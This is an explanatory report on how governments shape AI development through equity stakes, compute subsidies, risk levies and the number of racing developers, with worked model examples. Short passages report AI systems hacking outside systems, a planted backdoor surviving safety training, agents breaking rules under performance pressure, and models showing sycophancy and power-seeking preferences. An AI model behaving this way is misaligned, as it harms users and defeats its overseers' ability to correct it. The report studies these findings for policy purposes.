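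A government concerned mainly with its budget would be more reluctant to restrict AI companies if it owned shares in them, but it already has an interest in their profits through taxes. The federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of taxable profit, and a 5 percent stake in the remainder would raise the government's claim to about 25 percent. The political effect may be stronger, because a fund that paid citizens from AI profits would give millions of voters a reason to oppose rules that lower share prices, and companies can already spend money to influence policy. A stake in a single developer would also tempt the government to favor that company over its rivals. Altman's plan would reduce this problem by including all the leading developers.

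Defenders of public ownership can reply that shares bring votes and potentially valuable information. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A government director might have heard those warnings in time to act. But shares don't always bring such access. The US government took its stake in Intel in 2025 without a board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The NSA, meanwhile, examines unreleased models without owning shares.

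A golden share gives a government a veto over particular company decisions, such as a sale or a move abroad, with little or no claim on earnings. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over releasing a model that had failed a safety test, and it would give the treasury no reason to want a higher share price.

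A government can use any power of this kind for whatever it wants at the time. Officials worried about encryption could have used it in 2026 to enforce a pause. The Department of Defense could have used a controlling vote at Anthropic to remove the limits on autonomous weapons.

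## How the price of compute changes spending on safety

A government can also influence developers without owning shares in them, by changing what they pay for compute. Subsidies and public data centers lower that price, and taxes raise it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) began the study of how such changes affect safety. Cheaper compute lets a developer do more safety work, but also build more powerful systems that are harder to make safe. In the paper's model, either effect can be larger, depending on how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves.

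### Safety taxes and risk levies

The safety tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safe, not a payment to a government. A high safety tax gives the developer a reason to cut corners on safety. A risk levy is a payment to the government, meant to make cutting those corners expensive. A general tax on compute is a poor substitute for a risk levy because it also raises the price of safety work.

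### The model

Each firm buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance is

p = bX_p^β,

and its safety is

s = aX_s^α × p^(−θ).

The constants a and b measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how strongly each responds to more compute. If β is one half, a firm needs four times the compute to double its performance. The exponent θ measures the conflict between performance and safety. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the firm adds safety compute. When θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the safety tax might be small or absent for self-driving cars, since few people would buy an unsafe one.

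The quantity s is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean nine chances in ten. A firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, and the prize is worth 1. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and each firm loses d. (In the earlier contest between two countries, d was a loss per unit of effort.) Let σ be the probability that no disaster occurs. If every firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, a firm's expected payoff is

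σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p).

In this case, Jensen and colleagues calculate σ by multiplying the firms' chances of avoiding a disaster, which suits accidents that could happen in any laboratory during training or testing. Two firms that are each 90 percent safe then give a σ of 81 percent. Jensen and colleagues also consider a case in which only the winner can cause a disaster, which suits a danger that only the most advanced system poses. σ is then the average of the firms' chances, weighted by how likely each is to win, and the same two firms give a σ of 90 percent. The first term of the payoff also changes, to q times the firm's own chance of avoiding a disaster, because a firm that wins collects the prize only if its own system is safe.

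The model is too complicated to solve with a general formula, so Jensen and colleagues wrote a program in which each firm repeatedly picks its best reply to the others until no firm changes its choice. They checked each of their four claims at many combinations of parameter values, concentrating on those they thought most plausible. They describe the results as robust observations, not proofs, so a claim could still fail at values they did not test.

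### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Claim 1 concerns identical firms that all pay the same price. Dearer compute raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ > α/β. (A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the abstract, the formal claim and the algebra all agree.)

To derive the condition, suppose a firm multiplies both kinds of compute by c > 1. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of safety by c^α, and the extra performance multiplies them by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply the odds by c^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ > α/β. If α and β are both one half, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies the odds by about 0.84 when θ is 1.5, and by about 1.19 when θ is 0.5.

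Firms can also change how they divide their compute. With independent risks, a firm that sets the gain from a little more of each kind of compute equal to its price will spend

rX_s = ασ(q + d)/(1 + s) on safety, and

rX_p = βσ[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d)/(1 + s)] on performance.

With identical firms, q is fixed, so the price affects these amounts only by changing s. If θ equals α/β, halving the price leaves the odds unchanged, and each firm spends the same money and gets twice the compute. Otherwise, the extra compute changes the odds and the firms adjust their spending, which makes the change in the odds smaller but doesn't reverse it.

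Suppose there are two firms, each would lose half the value of the prize in a disaster, and a is set so that each firm's odds of safety are 9 when compute costs 1. When θ is 1.5, each firm buys 0.0405 units of compute for safety and the same for performance. If the price halves, each buys 0.085 units for safety and 0.072 for performance. Safety now gets the larger share, yet each firm's odds of safety fall to 8.4, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 81 to 79.9 percent. When θ is 0.5, the same price cut raises that chance from 81 to 82.8 percent. A developer that reports spending a growing share of its compute on safety may therefore be getting less safe.

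Claim 1 also applies to price changes that no government chose. If better chips make compute cheaper for everybody, the same condition determines whether safety rises or falls.

### Subsidizing one firm

Claim 2 is that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided firms lose something in a disaster. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. When θ is high, a firm that gets a modest discount builds more powerful systems without fully offsetting the added danger, and its rival is still close enough to put pressure on it. As the discount grows, the rival becomes practically unable to compete, so the subsidized firm can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

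The discount may have to be very large to make a disaster less likely. In the example with θ at 1.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 81.0 to 80.7 percent if one firm pays half price. It rises to 81.4 percent if that firm pays a tenth of the price, and to 84.1 percent if it pays about 1.5 percent of what its rival pays. At that lowest price, the subsidized firm uses roughly six times as much compute for safety as for performance.

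Jensen and colleagues add that Claim 2 depends on a fixed prize. Performance in their model determines who wins but not how much winning is worth. If a firm values better AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, it has a reason to keep improving its AI even without a serious rival, and the claim is no longer strictly true. For example, a government that pays for a national champion's lead because it wants military capability is unlikely to let the firm spend most of the money on safety once the rival falls behind.

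### Which firm to subsidize

If a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, it has to choose which firm to subsidize. Claim 3 compares two firms that differ only in b, their productivity at performance. If the firms' risks are independent, subsidizing the more productive firm is worse for safety than subsidizing its competitor when θ is low, and better when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive firm is better whenever θ is above −1.

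A subsidy to the leader widens the gap between the firms. When θ is low, both firms are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners to stay in the race. When θ is high, both are reluctant to invest in safety, and a wider gap relieves some of the pressure on the leader. But even when subsidizing the leader is safer than subsidizing its competitor, it can be less safe than giving no subsidy. In an example where one firm is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute, giving no subsidy is safest at the highest values of θ.

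Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious firm as one that believes *a* is low, meaning that safety takes a lot of work. Claim 4 says that subsidizing this firm is better than subsidizing its competitor if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two firms' beliefs differ enough. If the firms' beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidizing the firm that thinks safety is easier can be better. The claim also fails when risks are independent.

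The paper's appendix also considers an alternative definition of a safety-conscious firm as one that expects to lose more in a disaster. Under this definition, subsidizing the less careful firm is better for many values of the parameters. That firm responds strongly to competition, so a subsidy that puts it ahead lets it spend more on safety, while its more careful rival doesn't sacrifice much safety to keep up. Subsidizing the more careful firm makes the other reduce its safety efforts, and the more careful firm may not be able to make up for that. In one example, where one firm expects to lose twice as much as the other, subsidizing the less careful firm is better at every value of θ. If safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidizing the more careful firm becomes better once θ is high enough.

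A government that wants to reward responsible developers would therefore need to know why they are careful and how much they differ from their rivals. All these firms also want to win, and Jensen and colleagues note that their analysis would not apply to a developer that cared only about safety.

### When the rival state matches the subsidy

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a single outside party sets prices, but a two-level model has at least two governments. The following inference from their formulas assumes one firm in each country. If one state subsidizes its firm, Claim 2 describes the result. If the rival state matches the subsidy, both firms pay less and Claim 1 applies. The table continues the earlier example with independent risks.

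| Subsidies | Chance of no disaster, θ = 1.5 | Chance of no disaster, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| One state pays half | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| Both states pay half | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| One state pays 90 percent | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Both states pay 90 percent | 77.4% | 86.5% |

When θ is 1.5, a state that pays 90 percent of its firm's compute costs slightly lowers the risk of disaster if the rival state pays nothing. If the rival matches the subsidy, the risk is higher than if neither state had paid. Larger matched subsidies raise the risk further. If both firms paid only 1.5 percent of the full price, the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall to 74.9 percent, whereas the same discount for only one firm would raise it to 84.1 percent.

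The rival may well match the subsidy. Suppose each state adds a security premium of 5 to the prize of 1, bears the same disaster cost as its firm, and can pay either 90 percent or nothing. With θ at 1.5, each state gets 2.25 if neither subsidizes and 1.47 if both do. If only one subsidizes, it gets 2.65 and its rival gets 1.34. Subsidizing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the states end up in another prisoner's dilemma, this time one that raises the risk of disaster as well as wasting money. If the premium were below about 2.5, neither state would find so large a subsidy worthwhile.

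When θ is 0.5, matching is good for safety because each subsidy lowers the risk that both states face, though they may still waste money on the competition. Whether a subsidy race is dangerous therefore depends on how θ compares with α/β. If each country has several firms, a subsidy by one state alone still lowers the price for a group of competitors, so its effect falls between Claims 1 and 2.

### How safety work scales with compute

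Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on this in 2023. They cited two studies suggesting that some measures of safety improve with compute according to a power law, as performance does. More direct measurements are now available, and the following algebra relates them to Claim 1. To keep s constant as performance compute X_p grows, a firm must increase its safety compute in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α). Cheaper compute is bad for safety when this exponent is above 1, because safety compute then has to grow faster than performance compute.

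Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimates exponents of this kind. The first estimate uses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which trained text classifiers of different sizes to resist attacks. Canale calculated how much compute each classifier needed before attacks succeeded no more than 10 percent of the time. For the other estimates, Canale trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, until they met fixed targets for three kinds of bad answer. In both sets of data, an exponent of 1 means that the compute needed for the correction grows in proportion to the size of the model.

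| What the training corrected | Largest model (parameters) | Exponent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to attacks (spam classifiers) | 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

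Most of these exponents are clearly below 1, which suggests that cheaper compute would make AI safer. For the spam classifiers, the correction took about 0.3 percent of the original training compute in the smallest model and 0.03 percent in the largest. The result for agreeing with users is too uncertain to classify.

The evidence is weaker for the largest models, which matter most. In the Qwen2.5 models, the exponents for false answers and risky preferences rise with size. They are −0.05 and 0.48 across the whole range, but 0.63 and 0.59 from 7 billion parameters up, and the estimates at 72 billion are close to 1, with wide intervals. Canale proves that exponents should rise in this way if a developer has to correct several problems whose costs grow at different rates. Slow-growing costs make up most of the total for small models, but fast-growing costs overtake them as models get larger,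 so measurements on small models underestimate the cost of correcting larger ones.

Hidden problems are also harder to correct. Canale planted a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model write a hostile message, and then tried to remove it by training. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size, but when the trainer didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. We can't estimate an exponent from this test because most of the attempts failed, but more compute for ordinary safety training would evidently not have solved the problem cheaply. Canale's figures also leave out the cost of finding failures. In the larger models, evaluation alone took between 45 and 71 percent of the computing time.

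Cheaper compute also helps attackers. Canale tested the classifiers against an attack of fixed strength, but *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that when attackers and defenders both increase their compute, attackers benefit more than defenders at every model size studied. It also found signs that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

Even the sign of θ may differ between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether AI agents break rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model was unsafe in 12.5 percent of cases where the smaller one was safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2 percent of cases where the smaller one was not, and worse in only 1.2 percent. The comparison covers two models in each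 family, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences in training. Still, the results are a reason not to use one value of θ for the whole industry.

Compute can now also replace some of the researchers who do safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to correct ten known problems, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Each method had about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents' scores rose steadily as they tried more methods, and the best methods still worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while human researchers were paid $150. On the seven problems for which humans had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average,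 although the humans could not revise theirs.

In the model's terms, such agents make safety work more productive and probably more responsive to compute, which would raise a and α. But developers can use similar agents to improve performance, which would raise b and β, and Claim 1 depends on the ratio between α and β. Chen and colleagues also studied only problems that existing tests can measure, and agents have no score to improve for failures that nobody has found.

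When safety research becomes more productive, developers may use part of the gain to go faster. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, a 25 percent increase in safety research productivity would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they respond by putting more of their compute into capability research, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. The model relies on plausible but unmeasured assumptions that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute a laboratory gives it.

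On balance, the measurements suggest an exponent below 1 for failures that developers can see and test, at least up to the sizes Canale studied. They don't settle whether the same holds for frontier models or hidden failures. A government that subsidizes compute because it expects safety to benefit is assuming that it does.

### Charging for risk instead

A risk levy could avoid this uncertainty if it fell only on performance compute, the dangerous part of development. In the two-firm example, doubling the price of all compute raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 81 to 82.1 percent when θ is 1.5, but lowers it to 79.0 percent when θ is 0.5. Doubling only the price of performance compute raises the chance to 84.4 percent when θ is 1.5 and to 82.8 percent when θ is 0.5. This result is again inferred from the formulas of Jensen and colleagues. With α and β at one half, such a levy improves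 safety whenever θ is above zero, so the government doesn't need to know whether θ is above 1.

A tax meant to spare safety work has to distinguish the compute used for it from other compute. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, stress that officials should be able to verify the tax base from records and that the base should closely track the harm. They warn that a tax on every kind of training could discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own purposes, even where this is beneficial. Much safety work also involves adapting existing models, so a tax on all training would come close to a general compute tax. Exempting safety work would give developers a strong incentive to label their other research as safety work.

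Setting the tax rate is also hard. In principle, a corrective (Pigouvian) tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the harms that AI developers don't pay for, but they call estimates of its probability inherently speculative. They still see practical advantages in a tax, because tax authorities already know how to audit companies and the US Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority, while most other laws need more support. But a tax can push computing to places that don't charge it.

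Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to hold the developer that deploys liable for a disaster instead of relying on its fear of one. Two players decide whether to deploy an AI system that has a probability π of being safe. Deployment costs I, a safe system is worth V to whoever deploys first, and an unsafe one causes each player a loss of D. Suppose π is one half, I is 10, V is 60 and D is 100. The player that deploys first expects to lose 30, while the one that waits expects to lose 50, so each would rather go first despite the expected loss. If D doubles to 200, the expected losses become 80 and 100, but the difference is still 20 because an unsafe system harms both players equally, whichever one deploys it. Tan finds that private liability of 2D, the combined loss to both players, would remove the range of values in which players deploy at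 an expected loss.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally unsafe system if the first player waits. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a firm's own safety spending changes the probability of disaster, so the loss d affects its choices. If waiting gave everyone time to make systems safer, a larger D would restrain Tan's players too.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* builds on Tan's framework but avoids the need for a government. A matchmaker arranges deals in which laboratories share compute, data and discoveries that don't affect their direct rivalry. It charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on safety research. Since a deal also brings dangerous AI closer, the fee equals the expected damage from that acceleration:

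fee = λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D.

The first factor is how much the chance of disaster rises for each year of safety research lost. It depends on λ, the rate at which safety research succeeds, and τ, the time available for it. The second factor is how many years earlier deployment happens because of the deal. It depends on k, the factor by which the deal multiplies the laboratories' combined value, and μ, the rate at which that value grows without the deal. If λ is 0.1 a year, τ is 10 years, k is 1.1 and μ is 0.5, the deal brings deployment forward by 0.4 years and adds about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so the fee is about 1.5 percent of D.

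Laboratories will pay the fee only if it is less than their gain from the deal and less than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. The proposal assumes that the gain far exceeds any reasonable fee. But if the two laboratories are worth 120 together and gain 12 from the deal, they would refuse it if D were above about 815, which is less than seven times their combined value. A worldwide catastrophe could easily cost more than that. The correct fee would then prevent the deals, which avoids the extra acceleration but leaves no money for safety research. The fee also doesn't affect laboratories that race without making deals, whereas a government could impose a levy on every developer in its territory.

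The proposal notes that some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems. If too much of the work the matchmaker funds has this effect, collecting and spending more money can't make safety catch up with capability. In a stricter version of the calculation, expanding the scheme far enough becomes counterproductive if the funded work speeds up capabilities at all. The proposal would therefore have the matchmaker fund only projects whose measured connection to capabilities falls below a limit. It acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to tell how much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, helps safety rather than capabilities.

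## Who gains from public and subsidized compute

The model of safety spending assumes that a government can set the price of compute. In practice, a state can build public data centers, pay part of firms' computing bills, speed up power connections and permits, or reserve capacity for chosen uses. Each policy lowers costs for different people, and the benefit of a subsidy may end up with someone other than its recipient.

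### Four ways to lower the cost of compute

Public data centers lower costs for the users who get access, usually academic researchers, public agencies and small companies. They therefore contribute more to science and domestic adoption than to the race.

The effect of a state subsidy to firms depends on who qualifies. Subsidizing the training of frontier models directly lowers the cost of race effort. Subsidizing the adaptation of existing models for hospitals or law firms supports adoption, although developers also gain from the extra business.

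Faster power connections and permits mostly help the builders of the largest data centers, and so speed up the race. They cost the treasury little but can be worth a lot to those builders. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, a year's delay on a $10 billion data center costs its owner about $1 billion, not counting the value its chips lose as they go out of date. Other electricity users may pay higher bills if the power supply doesn't grow as fast as demand.

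Reserving computing capacity lets a state choose how it is used, such as for safety testing or medical research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of influence "allocation". Its examples include favoring beneficial uses, spreading access within and between countries, and changing the overall pace of AI progress. A reservation makes the most difference when its users could not have paid for the compute themselves. A well-funded start-up might use free computing time for work it had already planned and spend the savings on something else.

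### When a subsidy raises the price of chips

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up with the money from a subsidy. It depends on how buyers and sellers respond to prices, regardless of which of them the government pays.

Suppose developers in two countries buy chips from the same suppliers, who can deliver only 100 chips this year. At a price of p, each country's developers want 80 − p chips, so the price settles at 30 and each country gets 50 chips. If the home state pays 10 toward each chip its developers buy, they want 90 − p chips, and the price rises to 35.

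| Policy | Chip price | Home developers pay | Home developers buy | Foreign developers buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Home subsidy of 10 | 35 | 25 | 55 | 45 |
| Both states subsidize by 10 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Home state buys 10 units for other uses | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 |

The home subsidy costs taxpayers 550. It raises the suppliers' revenue by 500, and home developers gain 262.5 from the lower price they pay. If the suppliers are also at home, the country gains overall, at the expense of foreign developers. A country that imports all its chips loses 287.5, not counting any increase in its chance of winning the race.

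If both states subsidize, the suppliers collect the entire 1,000 and no developer gets an extra chip. Developers pay the same net price as before, so the subsidies would not have the safety effects of cheaper compute. If the home state instead buys chips for academic research or safety testing, it slows the race slightly, because that leaves fewer chips for developers in both countries.

Subsidies help developers more when supply can grow. If suppliers delivered two more units for each increase of 1 in the price, matched subsidies would raise the price only to 35. Developers would then pay 25 and buy 55 units in each country, so they would keep half of each subsidy. Chip factories take years to build, so the fixed-supply example is more realistic in the short run. The same reasoning applies when electricity is the scarce input. In that case, faster power connections would relieve the shortage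 instead of adding to demand.

### Subsidies for adapting models

Many companies fine-tune a provider's AI model, which means training it further on their own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines who gains when a government subsidizes the compute for fine-tuning. Its economic model has one provider and two competing application firms, like the legal companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tune OpenAI models. The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the fine-tuned model. Each firm then chooses how much data to use, which determines the quality of its product. Using V units of data costs the provider c_F·V² in compute and the firm c_V·V² in data preparation. Finally, the firms set their prices and consumers buy.

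The government pays a share of the provider's compute costs. The provider then charges less for fine-tuning, the application firms use more data, and their products improve. In this model, the subsidy always increases the provider's profit and benefits consumers. But consumers gain more than the government spends only if c_F + 2c_V is low enough and the subsidy rate isn't too high. (One paragraph of policy advice in the paper reverses the cost condition, but the abstract and the formal results both match the version given here.) The application firms can lose when compute is expensive, because they prepare more data and the provider charges more for each use.

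In a simplified version of the model where the two firms serve separate customers, consumers gain more than the subsidy costs only if c_F + 2c_V is below 1. The table assumes that c_V is 0.3 and that the government pays 20 percent of the compute bill.

| Gain per dollar of subsidy | Cheap compute (c_F = 0.1) | Expensive compute (c_F = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $1.64 | $0.64 |
| Provider | $0.90 | $0.82 |
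| Application firms | $0.48 | $0.09 |

The combined gains exceed a dollar in both columns because, as in the export model, firms with market power sell too little without a subsidy. Even when compute is expensive, a government that counts its firms' profits might therefore approve of the subsidy, but if the provider is foreign, the home country gains only 73 cents on the dollar. The provider's share of the gains stays in the country when Chinese cities subsidize companies that use Chinese models, but goes abroad when a European government pays for fine-tuning an American model.

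This kind of support also intensifies the race. In the cheap-compute example, the provider's profit rises by 8 percent. If that profit is the prize that developers compete for, total race effort also rises by 8 percent in the contest model, even though the government paid only for adoption. Qian and colleagues leave out rival providers and foreign governments, so this effect is an inference from combining the two models.

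### When developers raise their fees

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer that can respond to a subsidy by changing its fee and how open its model is. Openness here means how much information, tooling and permission the developer gives customers to adapt the model. Greater openness attracts business now but makes it easier for customers to switch to a rival's model later. Experience with the developer's own model makes switching harder, and a number k measures the strength of this effect.

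If k is high, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer gains experience and stays. A per-use subsidy can undermine this strategy because the customer uses the model more at any given fee, and the developer earns more from the additional use if the fee is high.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the developer can charge 0.8 or 2.5, and a government subsidy pays the customer 0.5 per use. When k is 0.185, the paper's formulas imply that the developer charges 0.8 without the subsidy and 2.5 with it. The customer's net cost per use rises from 0.8 to 2. Openness falls from 0.64 to 0.38, and first-period use falls from 3.43 to 2.08. The developer gains, but the customer and the public are worse off, even before counting the subsidy's cost.

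But when k is between about 0.05 and 0.07, the same subsidy leads the developer to make its model fully open and accept that the customer will leave. Both developers, the customer and consumers then gain, not counting the subsidy's public cost.

The harmful range in this illustration is narrow, from about 0.180 to 0.187. For most other values the developer keeps its old fee, so the customer gets the whole subsidy. But that is partly because the model allows only two fees. A developer that could charge any amount and cared only about current revenue would raise its fee by half the subsidy.

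Subsidies have had similar effects in American housing. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which more generous vouchers raised rents but barely improved the homes or neighborhoods. They suggest exploring subsidy conditions on both price and openness, since a developer could respond to a limit on one by changing the other. Their model doesn't show that such conditions would work.

### How large the programs are

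The European Union opened bidding in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories," large data centers that private consortia will build and run. The plan calls for at least 600,000 advanced chips across the seven sites. It would cost about €30 billion, with €10 billion coming from the EU and its member states (DW, 2026). But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at only about €1 billion, which member states should match. The rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed on.

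The public money will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes governments as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky. The builders benefit first, because guaranteed sales make borrowing easier. Users gain if the governments resell the time cheaply or if the sites would not have existed otherwise. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that the chips will still be American, so much of the money will leave Europe.

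The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is much smaller and serves mainly academic research. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, with over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations center, which covers coordination but not new machines (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). A separate $100 million program will start with ten regional computing hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

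Chinese cities pay part of companies' computing bills, often through vouchers. Qian and colleagues report that Shenzhen covers up to half of a firm's costs and Beijing up to 30 percent, within fixed annual budgets.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, gives figures for the largest private plans.

| Program or plan | Amount | Source of money |
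|---|---|---|
| Stargate, US-led data centers | $500 billion | US technology companies and an Emirati state fund |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, by 2027 | $84 billion | Private |
| EU gigafactories | About $34 billion | One third public |
| US regional hubs | $100 million | Public |
| Shenzhen compute subsidy | About $70 million a year | Public |
| Beijing compute subsidy | About $14 million a year | Public |

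These amounts cover different periods, and some are ambitions rather than contracts, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. If a developer's chance of winning equaled its share of the money, a European developer with all seven gigafactories to itself and Stargate as its only rival would have about a 6 percent chance. With one site, it would have about a 1 percent chance. The sites will actually serve many users and should open around the second half of 2028, so they are unlikely to change who leads.

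The private sector owned 80 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019, according to Späth. Governments are therefore more likely to affect the frontier race through permits, electricity or rules for private data centers than through their own computers. Public compute can still matter a great deal for academic research, where a few million dollars pays for work that would not otherwise happen.

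### Why states behind the frontier buy compute

Späth argues that states compete in two separate contests. The United States and China compete for the lead, and coming second is a serious loss. Other countries compete over the terms on which they depend on foreign technology, which Späth calls managed dependency. The United States has about three quarters of the computing capacity in Späth's figures, China 15 percent and the EU around 5 percent, so Europe's spending would look wasteful if every state were competing to build the best model.

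The argument relies on models that anyone can download. In Späth's account, these catch up with the best closed models within three to six months, partly through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A country can then adapt an open model for its army, hospitals or factories without training its own. It mainly needs enough computing power to run the model and people who know how to use it.

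Public compute is a form of insurance against losing access to foreign computing services. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), and European leaders fear that foreign governments could use this dependence against them. An American cloud company could cut off a European customer in a day if the US government ordered it to. Chips already installed in Europe would probably keep running for years, even if no new ones arrived.

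A rough calculation shows when such insurance is worth buying. Suppose governments spend €10 billion over seven years, or about €1.4 billion a year, and each year carries a 1 percent chance of a year-long cutoff. The spending breaks even if the gigafactories would preserve €140 billion worth of services during a cutoff, less than 1 percent of the EU's annual output. Europe could reasonably accept that bet, but it would have to reserve enough capacity for essential services and have models ready to run on it.

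EuroHPC JU also lists frontier training among the gigafactories' uses. This fits Späth's argument less well, because Späth thinks most states make a mistake when they try to win at the frontier. Training one very large model requires chips that are close together and free for months, while hospitals and small companies need reliable access every day, so a government that promises both may not do either well.

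Späth also warns that open models might stop catching up if developers found a way to prevent distillation. Countries that had relied on them would then have computers but no comparable models to run. More capable AI may also need more compute per use, so a site that could run a country's essential services in 2028 might be too small a few years later.

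## One national developer or several

A government that pays for compute can also influence how many developers share it. It can merge them into a national champion, pool their chips in one project, or use merger law to keep them apart. The number of developers affects how hard they race and how much they spend on safety, even if the country's total resources stay the same.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

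In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI is more dangerous and tends to arrive sooner.

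The contest formula suggests why. If one of N identical firms becomes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by about (1 − 1/N) percent, which is zero for a lone firm, 0.5 percent for one of two, and 0.9 percent for one of ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there, rather than a positive one, yet the firms still race. A simple example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. A firm that puts a fraction a of its resources into speed builds safe AGI with probability 0.7(1 − a). Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total speed, each firm chooses a = (N − 1)/(3N − 1), where N is the number of firms.

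| Firms (N) | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of AGI to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 40 |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | 12 |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | 52% | −3 |

The critical number here is five. With ten firms, a firm that drops out still expects to lose 52, because the other nine could cause a catastrophe without it. If it stays in, it expects to lose only 47, because it might win the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris 2026). This reasoning could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

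In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when there are more than the critical number. A plausible reason is that firms are impatient for AGI if they expect to gain from it. Extra resources bring AGI close, so more speed matters less to them and they can put more into safety. If firms expect AGI to do harm, they hold back partly to postpone it, and they have less reason to do so when extra resources leave little time to gain by waiting.

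A limit on compute could therefore backfire in a country with two or three developers. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper compute depended on how fast safety gets harder as performance improves. A government may need to know both this rate and the number of competitors to predict what a subsidy will do.

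### A cautious public developer

According to UChicago Harris, the model also supports the case for a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could reach AGI more safely, and private competitors might become more careful in response.

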